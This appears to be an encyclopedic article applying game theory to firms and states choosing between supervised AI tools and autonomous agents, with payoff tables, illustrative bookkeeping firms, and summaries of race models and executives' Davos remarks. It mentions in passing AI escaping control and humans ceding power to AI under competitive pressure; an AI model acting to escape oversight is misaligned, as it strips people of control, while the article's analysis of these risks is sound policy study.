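# Unilateral restraint and defection when rivals deploy autonomous AI agents

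## Tools, agents and the argument that restraint loses

Unilateral restraint in AI means that one firm or state limits how far its AI systems act on their own while its competitors remain free to deploy more autonomous ones. The restrained party might use AI only to draft, predict and recommend, leaving every decision to a person, or it might let an AI system act but require its approval for each step. Competitors that drop those conditions may work faster or more cheaply. AI safety writers have debated since at least 2012 whether the restrained party can maintain its restraint, and economists and game theorists have long studied similar problems in arms races and climate policy.

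### Tools, agents and the degrees between them

Karnofsky (2012) gave an early account of the distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. In his account, both tools and agents first calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity. A tool then summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Where programmers can separate the two steps, they can run the same software as a tool or an agent.

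Here, tool AI means AI that gives information or proposals while people decide and act. An AI agent chooses and carries out sequences of actions without a person approving each one. Others use the terms more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent and quoted differing definitions from two developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Neither mentions whether a person approves each action, which is the feature that matters for competition because approval takes time and adds to wage costs.

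Some researchers want to build systems that remain tools by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only generates hypotheses about the world and computes the probability of answers to questions. Most products fall somewhere between tools and agents. Graded scales of automation are much older than language models, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

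Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale of five levels around the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the AI when needed.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the execution with it, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or reaches a consequential action.
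- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. So a firm can limit an agent's autonomy without buying a worse model, and it can also loosen those limits in small steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users of a coding agent who stop approving each step, yet interrupt more often when something looks unusual. This different kind of supervision is hard to classify as either high or low autonomy.

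### Two bookkeeping firms

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, sell the same bookkeeping service and rent the same AI model. At Alder a clerk approves every payment and every correction before the software makes it. At Birch the software acts, and a manager reads the log in the evening. (Alder sits near the bottom of the five-level scale in spite of the word "approver" at the fourth level, since an approver there signs off on only a few actions.)

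Alder exercises restraint by using only tool AI or closely supervised agents when more autonomous systems are available. A developer that withholds a finished model shows similar restraint. Alder would defect if it stopped requiring the clerk's approval. Defection here means abandoning restraint, whether or not anyone had promised it.

The autonomy premium is the proportional gain in competitive strength from deploying agents instead of tools. Suppose the AI takes four minutes to process a client's file and the clerk takes one minute to check it. Alder finishes a file in five minutes, or 12 an hour, and Birch in four minutes, or 15 an hour. If clients care only about speed, the premium is 25%. All the numbers for Alder and Birch are illustrations, not estimates.

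A real figure of the same size comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that business customers who let an automated check replace their own approval of each action ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The figure deserves some suspicion because Anthropic is reporting on its own product and doesn't describe the comparison group. Keener programmers may have adopted the setting first and would have shipped more anyway. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of competitive strength.

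### Gwern's argument

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by an independent researcher who publishes as Gwern, makes the fullest case that restraint loses. The argument has two parts, one about acting and one about intelligence.

The part about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by the time the other steps take. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, no improvement in the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

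The same arithmetic applies to Alder. If the AI becomes four times faster, it needs one minute for each file, so Alder takes two minutes and Birch takes one. The premium rises from 25% to 100%, although neither firm has changed its policy. However fast the AI becomes, each file at Alder still takes at least the clerk's one minute. Alder can hire more clerks to check files in parallel, which restores its output at a higher cost but doesn't shorten the delay on any single file. That delay could be fatal in trading, but in bookkeeping the wage bill probably matters more.

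Gwern adds that the human check may lose its value as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, on his account, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. People who only supervise also lose the skill they need to do it well. On this view, Alder pays for a clerk who slows the work and eventually makes it worse.

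Gwern argues that agents will also be better at the prediction and analysis that tools are for, because learning itself involves choices. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to compute on a hard case or which experiment to run next gets more out of the same resources. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human Go games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, which makes it equivalent to a tool, so it should match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. He acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

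Gwern concludes that users of agents will outcompete users of tools on two dimensions, and that reliance on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium". He concedes that agents are harder to build and may need far more computation to train. He also concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or even stop their adoption, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. He expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but doesn't specify how much worse they would have to be.

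The argument about acting applies directly to a firm like Alder. The argument about intelligence applies much less, because most of its evidence concerns choices made during training or inside a single computation. Alder can rent a model that learned by trial and error and still have a clerk approve each payment. The only learning it gives up is what a system could gain from a large volume of unsupervised work in actual use.

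In 2012, people had already put a version of this argument to Karnofsky, saying that developers would choose agents to gain power and outrace other teams. He answered that anyone willing to do this would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe design. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He didn't dispute that a reckless developer gains an advantage, but he treated the problem as one of controlling the people who deploy AI rather than of designing it safely.

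### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that tools and agents are rivals. He accepts that people will build useful agents, but expects the two to specialise, with tools supplying most of the intelligence and agents putting it to use. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak (2023) compares intelligence to physical strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and it makes sense to credit that strength to the person and machine together. Developers of language models, he observes, spend the vast majority of their computing resources on training the model to continue text, and the result is a general problem-solver with no goals of its own. Either a person or an AI agent adapted from the same model can use this problem-solver as a forklift.

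Barak expects that if many agents draw on one shared source of intelligence, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant actor. He does not promise that a world of competing agents would be safer.

Part of his premise has weakened since 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although more computing power for initial training still helps. This makes the forklift analogy a less complete description of current systems, but it doesn't show that intelligence now comes from agency, because some of those techniques only give the model more computation for each answer.

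Even if its premise holds, the reply answers only half of Gwern's argument. It gives a reason to think Alder's AI will be as clever as Birch's, since both firms rent the same one, but it doesn't remove the minute the clerk takes. Specialisation would protect Alder in a different way if some clients wanted reviewed advice and others wanted cheap automatic processing, because the two firms would no longer be selling the same thing.

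### Loss, response and safety

Arguments about restraint often conflate what the restrained party loses, how its rivals respond, and whether the world becomes safer. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, modelled an economy with autonomous agents growing on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one limited to tools. This is an estimate of the growth an entire economy would lose through restraint, assuming the agents are safe. It does not cover what happens to one restrained firm among unrestrained ones, or how much danger that firm's restraint removes.

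Suppose Alder and Birch each handle 1,000 files a day, and the software, unsupervised, pays one fraudulent invoice for every 100 files. If both firms let it act alone, 20 fraudulent payments go out each day. If Alder keeps its clerks and loses no clients, and the clerks stop eight of its ten fraudulent payments, the total falls to 12.

If half of Alder's clients move to Birch for the lower price, Alder handles 500 files and lets through one bad payment, while Birch handles 1,500 and lets through 15, for a total of 16. Losing half its business is ruinous for Alder's owners. The public is still better off than if Alder had defected, but the benefit is half what it was before the clients moved.

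Birch's response can change the total number of bad payments again. With Alder no longer competing with it on speed, Birch might add a check on large payments. If the check stops a third of Birch's bad payments, the total drops from 16 to 11, which is lower than when Alder kept all its clients. Birch might equally use its lead to cut prices and drop the evening review of the log, which would raise the total. Alder's losses up to the time of Birch's decision are the same in both cases.

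The reverse combination is also possible. Alder's clients might value the human check enough to cover its cost, so Alder loses nothing, but its clerks might approve everything, so the total stays at 20. Feng and colleagues warn of such rubber-stamping. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that its automated check did as well as human approval, or better, on every safety measure the company tested. A count of bad payments also leaves out the danger that an agent brings down a payment network on which both firms depend. Birch's agents could do that alone, however careful Alder is.

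### The vocabulary of game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models describe players, such as firms or states, and the strategies available to each.

A *payoff* is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, and it should include everything the player cares about. Alder's payoff might combine profit, legal liability and its owner's reluctance to harm strangers. Harm to other people counts only to the extent the player cares about it or has to pay for it. Much of the disagreement over restraint is about payoffs. For example, Gwern's prediction is much stronger for a firm that values speed than for one that a single bad payment could bankrupt.

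A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do, so it can change when their strategies change. For example, Alder might do best to keep its clerks as long as Birch keeps its own, but to drop them once Birch does.

A *dominant strategy* is better for a player than any alternative, whatever the others do. If dropping the clerks is dominant for Alder, neither news of Birch's plans nor a promise of restraint from Birch affects the decision. Establishing dominance requires showing that dropping the clerks is better for Alder even when Birch keeps its own, not only that agents beat tools in a market where rivals already use agents.

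A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Gwern uses the word more loosely in his phrase "highly unstable equilibrium". In game-theoretic terms, he claims that universal reliance on tools is not a Nash equilibrium, since any one user could gain by switching to agents. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and in some games the only one leaves every player worse off than an outcome they could have reached together.

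## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

People who write about AI competition often assume that restraint is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game whose only equilibrium leaves everyone worse off. Two other classic games, the stag hunt and chicken, start from similar facts. In all three, a firm wants its rival to hold back and would rather not be the only one holding back. The games differ in what a firm should do once it knows its rival's choice, and so in what it takes to keep both firms restrained. One small model can produce all three games.

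### Two firms and a shared danger

Suppose Alder and Birch compete for a prize worth 1, such as next year's profits from bookkeeping. If both keep their clerks, each gets half. If only one deploys agents, it wins a share p, which grows with its autonomy premium, and its restrained rival gets 1 − p. Agents may also cause a disaster, such as the collapse of the payment network, that leaves both firms with nothing. The firms survive a single deployment with probability s, and they survive with probability t if both deploy. Multiplying shares by chances of survival gives the expected payoffs, with Alder's first in each cell:

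| | Birch restrains | Birch deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 1/2, 1/2 | s(1 − p), sp |
| Alder deploys | sp, s(1 − p) | t/2, t/2 |

If Birch restrains, Alder gets 1/2 by restraining too and sp by deploying, so deploying is better when p exceeds 1/(2s). If Birch deploys, Alder gets s(1 − p) by restraining and t/2 by deploying, so deploying is better when p exceeds 1 − t/(2s). The game depends on which of these thresholds p exceeds.

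The table below shows four illustrative cases. In the cases with s = 0.8, each deployment has an independent 20% chance of disaster, so t is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the thresholds are 0.625 and 0.6.

| s, t and p | Both restrain | Lone deployer | Its restrained rival | Both deploy | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.64, 2/3 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.320 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.8, 0.64, 0.61 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.312 | 0.320 | Stag hunt |
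| 0.8, 0.64, 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0.320 | Restraint is dominant |
| 0.9, 0.4, 2/3 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.200 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder does better by deploying whether or not Birch does. It gets 0.533 rather than 0.5 if Birch holds back, and 0.32 rather than 0.267 if Birch deploys. Birch reasons the same way, so both deploy and each gets 0.32. Reassurance about Birch's plans can't change Alder's choice, so the firms need a binding rule that changes the payoffs. An expected fine of just over 0.033 for deploying would make restraint the better choice when the rival also holds back, and a fine of just over 0.053 would make it the better choice even when the rival deploys.

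The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. At p = 0.61 Alder's best response is to copy Birch, and there are two equilibria, one with both firms restrained and one with both deploying. Alder needs assurance rather than a threat of punishment. On these payoffs it should keep its clerks as long as it thinks Birch is at least 40% likely to do the same. Inspections or published logs might give it that confidence.

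At p = 0.55, neither firm needs a rule or a reassurance to hold back. A firm that deploys agents alone still takes 55% of the market, but the extra 5% doesn't make up for the danger.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the example, one deployment carries a 10% risk and two carry a 60% risk, perhaps because the firms' agents react to one another in ways nobody tested. Alder does better to deploy if Birch restrains. If Birch deploys, Alder gets 0.3 by restraining and 0.2 by deploying, so it has no reason to give up restraint even though it is outcompeted. Each firm therefore tries to make the other yield by committing to deployment first, for instance by publicly dismissing its clerks. If neither can commit first, each deploys with probability one half in the symmetrical equilibrium, and both deploy a quarter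 of the time.

Whether a stag hunt or chicken can arise depends on how much danger each deployment adds. The first adds 1 − s and the second adds s − t. A range of p produces a stag hunt if the second adds less than the first, or chicken if it adds more. When the risks are independent, the second always adds less, because it matters only if the firms have survived the first. The stag-hunt range can still be narrow. At s = 0.8 it runs only from 0.6 to 0.625, while at s = 0.5 it runs from 0.75 to 1.

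### Deadlock

With a fixed prize, both firms always prefer joint restraint to joint deployment, since deployment only adds danger. That changes if agents enlarge the prize. Suppose the total rises to 1.6 as soon as either firm deploys, with s = 0.8, t = 0.64 and p = 2/3. Joint deployment now gives each firm 0.512, slightly more than the 0.5 from joint restraint. A lone deployer gets 0.853 and its rival 0.427, so deploying is also the dominant strategy.

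Game theorists call this deadlock. To outsiders it looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms deploy and both may talk about the risks, but neither would sign a pact to stop. A rule that stopped both firms would make them worse off by their own estimate. It could still benefit their clients and the public if the firms' payoffs leave out some of the harm. The demand for such a rule would then have to come from outside the industry.

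### The case that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, and the case against

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct and then criticize the argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can act autonomously over long periods and matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The argument assumes that developers can build AGI soon and that sole control of it would give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other state. It also assumes that a rival with this advantage would threaten national security, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

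In their payoff matrix for this view, two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of these payoffs matters, and it makes racing the better choice for each state whatever the other does.

The incentive to race in the deployment game depends heavily on the assumption of a decisive advantage. That assumption puts p close to 1, which leaves the restrained state almost nothing, so a state always does better to match a rival that deploys. Against a restrained rival, racing is the better choice whenever s is above one half. A state that believed the winner would take everything, and thought losing no better than disaster, would race even if the race carried a 49% chance of destroying everyone.

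Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the matrix in three steps. First, they lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because racing magnifies several dangers. AGI might escape control, or its owners might misuse it. Rivals might start a preventive war, fast changes might overwhelm social institutions, and people might hand over power to AI bit by bit under competitive pressure. Technical work to make AI do what its developers intend addresses only the loss of control, and racing undermines that work. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds one. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

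This step makes the dilemma worse, but it is still a dilemma because the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are in the same order as before. The next step, which lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, matters more. A small lead may not bring domination, especially if rivals can steal the leader's model, imitate it through ordinary access or sabotage the leader's data centers. Racing alone now has the same payoff as joint restraint.

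Finally, the paper raises the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and bring benefits of its own. This makes the game a stag hunt. Any payoff above 3 would do the same, so the dispute is over whether a lone racer gains less than it would if nobody raced. The paper gives reasons to doubt that a lone racer gains so much, but it doesn't measure the gain. It shows which beliefs turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, but governments may not hold them.

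In the revised matrix, a state still does best to race if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. One state's racing can convince another that it has to race too. In July 2025 they argued that no AGI race was under way yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, talent still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. That evidence is now more than a year old, and it is about governments more than companies.

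They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which could change the best response to a rival that races. If a state would rather lose than join a two-sided race, the original matrix becomes chicken, and restraint becomes the dominant strategy in the revised one.

They favour both verification and enforcement, which suit different games. Verification lets each state check whether the other is keeping an agreement, which may be enough in a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement, which penalises cheating. They are unsure about deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, which might slow a race for a while but could escalate into war.

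The argument changes for firms in two opposing ways. A bookkeeping firm that falls behind usually keeps some clients and can rent a better model later, so p is lower than in a contest for world domination. A government can also impose a common rule on both firms, whereas no authority can do this for two rival states. But a firm can go bankrupt in a bad year, and it may ignore any disaster that ruins other people but not itself. The s in its private calculation is then too high, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma even though the prize is smaller.

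### What the Davos statements reveal

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, came close to describing their own payoffs in a joint session at Davos on 20 January 2026 (date from Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, 2026). According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good "so that we can get this right societally", but that it would require some coordination. Amodei expected human-level AI within perhaps one to two years and said he wished Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years were right.

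The moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

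Hassabis went further in another session. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he replied, "I think so." The article concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma. It also quoted Amodei as saying of a slower pace, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," but the Forum's transcript and another in the newsletter A Letter a Day attribute those words to Hassabis. Amodei implied, but never quite said, that he would slow down if his rivals did.

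Hassabis's answer to the question about a universal pause, if sincere, shows that he prefers joint restraint to a general race. That rules out only deadlock, because players in all the other games have the same preference. To tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, one would have to know whether he would still hold his own company back if every other company had stopped and nobody could punish him for going on.

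Amodei's remarks are a little more informative because he distinguished between his rivals. Asking for an enforceable agreement makes sense if he expects one side to be tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma. His confidence about Hassabis would fit a stag hunt, or a prisoner's dilemma that the two companies face repeatedly.

Such statements are also easy to make. Even in the stag hunt above, a firm that has already decided to deploy gets 0.488 if its rival restrains and only 0.32 if it doesn't, so the firm benefits from sounding cooperative if that could encourage its rival to restrain. An executive may also sincerely care about harm to the world that the company's investors do not count.

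In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the Davos remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down, but only if its rivals did. Their model gives a better reason than the remarks do to expect this. In the model, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster comes from developing the technology rather than using it, and depends only on how far the leader has gone. Each firm weighs this risk against the proportional growth in profit from going a little further. When the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

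The deployment game behaves the same way if a second deployment adds no danger (t = s). A firm then always does best to deploy if its rival does. At p = 0.6, it also does best to deploy against a restrained rival as long as s is above about 0.83. Below that, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Two firms could therefore start in a dilemma that only a binding rule would solve and later reach a stag hunt, where trustworthy information about each other is enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that this information has to arrive quickly, because if each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops.

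### Developers who imitate success

Real developers may copy whatever seems to be working for others, as players do in evolutionary game theory, rather than calculate best responses. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) began the evolutionary approach to AI races by simulating a population of 100 developers. Pairs of developers race through a number of rounds, W, earning a small benefit in each and a large prize, B, for finishing first. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, developers tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more.

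A developer that ignores the precautions saves their cost and moves v times as fast (the paper writes s for this speed). It also runs a risk r of a setback that wipes out its gains, and in each round someone may discover its unsafe conduct, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

In a short race the final prize outweighs everything else, and payoffs can be measured in units of B/W, the prize spread over the rounds. Two safe developers earn 1/2 each, and two unsafe developers earn (1 − r)v/2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns (1 − r)v and the safe one earns roughly nothing. When r exceeds 1 − 1/v, developers as a group therefore do better if all are safe.

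Imitation has a different threshold. It tends to favour the risk-dominant strategy, which is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe conduct averages 1/4 against such a rival and unsafe conduct averages 3(1 − r)v/4, so safety spreads only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). For a developer that gains 50% in speed by ignoring precautions, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues use them to mark out three zones, and the payoffs show which game lies underneath:

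| Risk r, with v = 1.5 | Zone in the model | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Innovation | Deadlock |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Dilemma | Stag hunt in which unsafe conduct spreads |
| Above 0.78 | Compliance | Stag hunt in which safe conduct spreads |

Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe conduct throughout the dilemma zone and warn that restricting it in the innovation zone would reduce welfare. Less regulation may be enough in the upper part of the dilemma zone, between 0.67 and 0.78, because a safe developer there has no incentive to defect against a safe rival. Credible assurance that the rival will act safely could therefore work, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would require penalties.

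The length of the race can change the game even when the risk stays the same. Suppose the risk is r = 0.6 and the speed advantage is v = 1.5. In a short race, unsafe conduct earns 0.6 against a safe rival while safe conduct earns 0.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a very long race, the final prize matters little and payoffs depend almost entirely on the income from each round. Suppose each round is worth 4, precautions cost 1 and unsafe conduct has a one-in-ten chance of being detected. Against a safe rival, safe conduct then earns 1 per round and unsafe conduct 0.86. Against an unsafe rival, safe conduct earns 0.84 and unsafe conduct 0.79. Safe conduct is now the dominant strategy, although the cost of precautions and the speed advantage have not changed.

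For some long races, Han and colleagues instead recommend encouraging risk, because developers would earn more if they all took it. They measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so the recommendation holds for society only if outsiders bear little of the harm. The simulations also can't establish that people running real companies imitate in this way, which needs to be tested in experiments with human players.

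The short race is never a game of chicken because a safe developer wins none of the final prize against an unsafe one, even when the unsafe one suffers a setback. This corresponds to p = 1 in the deployment game. A careful developer would have more reason to stay careful if it kept part of the market or took over a failed rival's customers.

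## How large an advantage makes a firm abandon restraint

The outcome of the deployment game depends on p, the share of the prize that a lone deployer takes from a restrained rival. Alder's owners can't observe p before they decide. At best they can estimate the autonomy premium, for instance by timing the clerk. To tell whether a 25% premium is enough to make them drop the clerk, they need a model that turns strength into market share.

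### From strength to market share

Economists often model how a firm's strength affects its share of a prize with a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. Each firm's strength is raised to the power m, and its share is the result divided by the sum of the results for all the firms. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. A firm twice as strong as its only rival gets two thirds of the prize at m = 1, four fifths at m = 2 and 97% at m = 5. The shares can also stand for chances of winning the whole prize, and a firm that cares only about its average payoff will act the same way in either case.

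If a restrained firm has a strength of 1 and a deployer has a strength of 1 + a, where a is the autonomy premium, the lone deployer's share is

p = (1 + a)^m / ((1 + a)^m + 1).

With Alder's premium of 25%, p is 0.56 at m = 1, 0.61 at m = 2 and 0.75 at m = 5, although the software saves the same minute in all three markets. If, as before, s is 0.8 and each deployment carries an independent risk, restraint is dominant in the least decisive market (m = 1), while the game is a stag hunt at m = 2 and a prisoner's dilemma in the most decisive market (m = 5).

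Deploying alone beats joint restraint when sp is greater than 1/2. The ratio of the deployer's share to its rival's, p/(1 − p), equals (1 + a)^m, and it has to exceed 1/(2s − 1). The threshold premium is therefore

(2s − 1)^(−1/m) − 1.

At s = 0.8, the premium needed for a firm to abandon restraint is 67% for m = 1, 29% for m = 2 and 11% for m = 5. At s = 0.98 and m = 1, it is only about 4%. When s is one half or less, no premium is large enough, because even the whole prize isn't worth a gamble that fails at least half the time. These values of s and m are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a real market in AI agents.

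A lower premium may be enough to make a firm deploy once a rival has done so. With independent risks, s = 0.8 and m = 1, Alder does better to deploy after Birch has if its premium is above 50%. With a premium of 60%, it would keep its clerks only as long as Birch did.

In the formula, decisiveness matters as much as danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly finds that when states race to build a dangerous military technology, the race is usually more dangerous if a small lead in performance makes a big difference to the chance of victory.

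### More competitors

Suppose n equally strong firms share the market, so each gets 1/n under joint restraint. A lone deployer gains if (1 + a)^m exceeds (n − 1)/(sn − 1), provided that sn is greater than 1. The threshold premiums for s = 0.8 are:

| Number of firms | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 29% | 11% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% | 7% |
| 10 | 29% | 13% | 5% |
| Very many | 25% | 12% | 5% |

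The threshold falls as the number of rivals grows because a firm with a smaller share has more to gain. With one rival, Alder has half the market and can at most double its share. With nine, it could multiply its share by up to ten, while the danger of a deployment stays the same. In a market with very many firms and m = 1, a deployer's share grows almost in proportion to its strength, so the premium only has to offset the risk (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Most of the fall comes with the first few extra competitors.

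Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the number of firms also affects how the industry divides its resources between speed and safety. In their model, spending scarce resources on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending them on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

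This result assumes that a fixed total of resources is divided among more firms. An entrant that brings new money also increases that total. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains in an article on the paper that when there are few competitors, firms may use additional resources to improve safety as well as capability. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

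The article also reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In the deployment game, such a commitment doesn't change what competitors do when one strategy is dominant. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms adjust their speed gradually, so a competitor can respond partially.

### Harm that the firm can ignore

In the threshold formula, s reflects only disasters that wipe out the firm's own winnings. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident, but only one accident in ten ruins the firm that deployed it, and the rest harm clients and strangers instead. The firm's s is then 0.98 rather than 0.8. With two firms and m = 1, the threshold premium drops from 67% to 4%, even though the agent is just as dangerous.

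Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a developer adds but doesn't bear. This externality is likely to be largest for harms that are hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source.

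Liability can return some of this cost to the firm. If a court makes the firm pay damages worth half the prize after every accident that it survives, deploying alone is worth 0.98p − 0.18 × 0.5, and the threshold premium rises from 4% to 51%. But a court can't collect more than the firm has. If every accident costs the firm all its winnings, the threshold premium returns to 67%, and greater harm to other people doesn't raise it further. The threshold would be higher for a firm that has other assets to lose or an insurer that charges for the risk.

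A firm's decision also depends on whether an accident would hurt the firm that caused it more heavily than its rivals. Suppose Birch is going to deploy anyway, a second deployment adds no danger, and a disaster would hurt both firms equally. Alder then faces the same expected harm whether or not it deploys, so the harm doesn't affect its decision. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* contains an extreme version, in which firms in a sufficiently large market race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

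The deployment game reproduces this if a disaster costs each firm three times the prize. With s = 0.8 and p = 2/3, joint deployment is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to each firm. A firm that restrains itself while its rival deploys gets 0.27 − 0.6 = −0.33, so each firm would deploy if it expected its rival to, even though it would expect to lose money. Neither firm would deploy first, because a lone deployer gets about −0.07 and joint restraint gives each firm 0.5.

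*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a race in which the winner gets almost everything. Making the shared catastrophe worse doesn't deter the racers, and only widens the range of conditions under which they deploy at an expected loss. The paper finds that private liability can deter them if governments design it well. It argues that this holds even when the risk is human extinction, after which no court would remain to enforce liability, because a developer about to deploy can't tell whether a failure would be extreme or merely costly, since both would come from the same flaw. Fear of paying for a lesser failure can therefore prevent the worst one, provided lesser failures are likely and expensive enough to worry the developer.

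Conscience could have the same effect as liability if owners act on it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. In their model, any concern for losses to society makes a slower pace easier to sustain.

### Giving up some safety to win

A developer can also cut corners without abandoning safety altogether. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work on AI races extends. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

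The winner's chance of success equals its safety level. If the winner fails, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. If it succeeds, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × e × safety/µ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when safety equals µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en.

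With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth. The maximum capability µ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners, so a low µ resembles high decisiveness. As µ approaches zero, teams give up all precautions.

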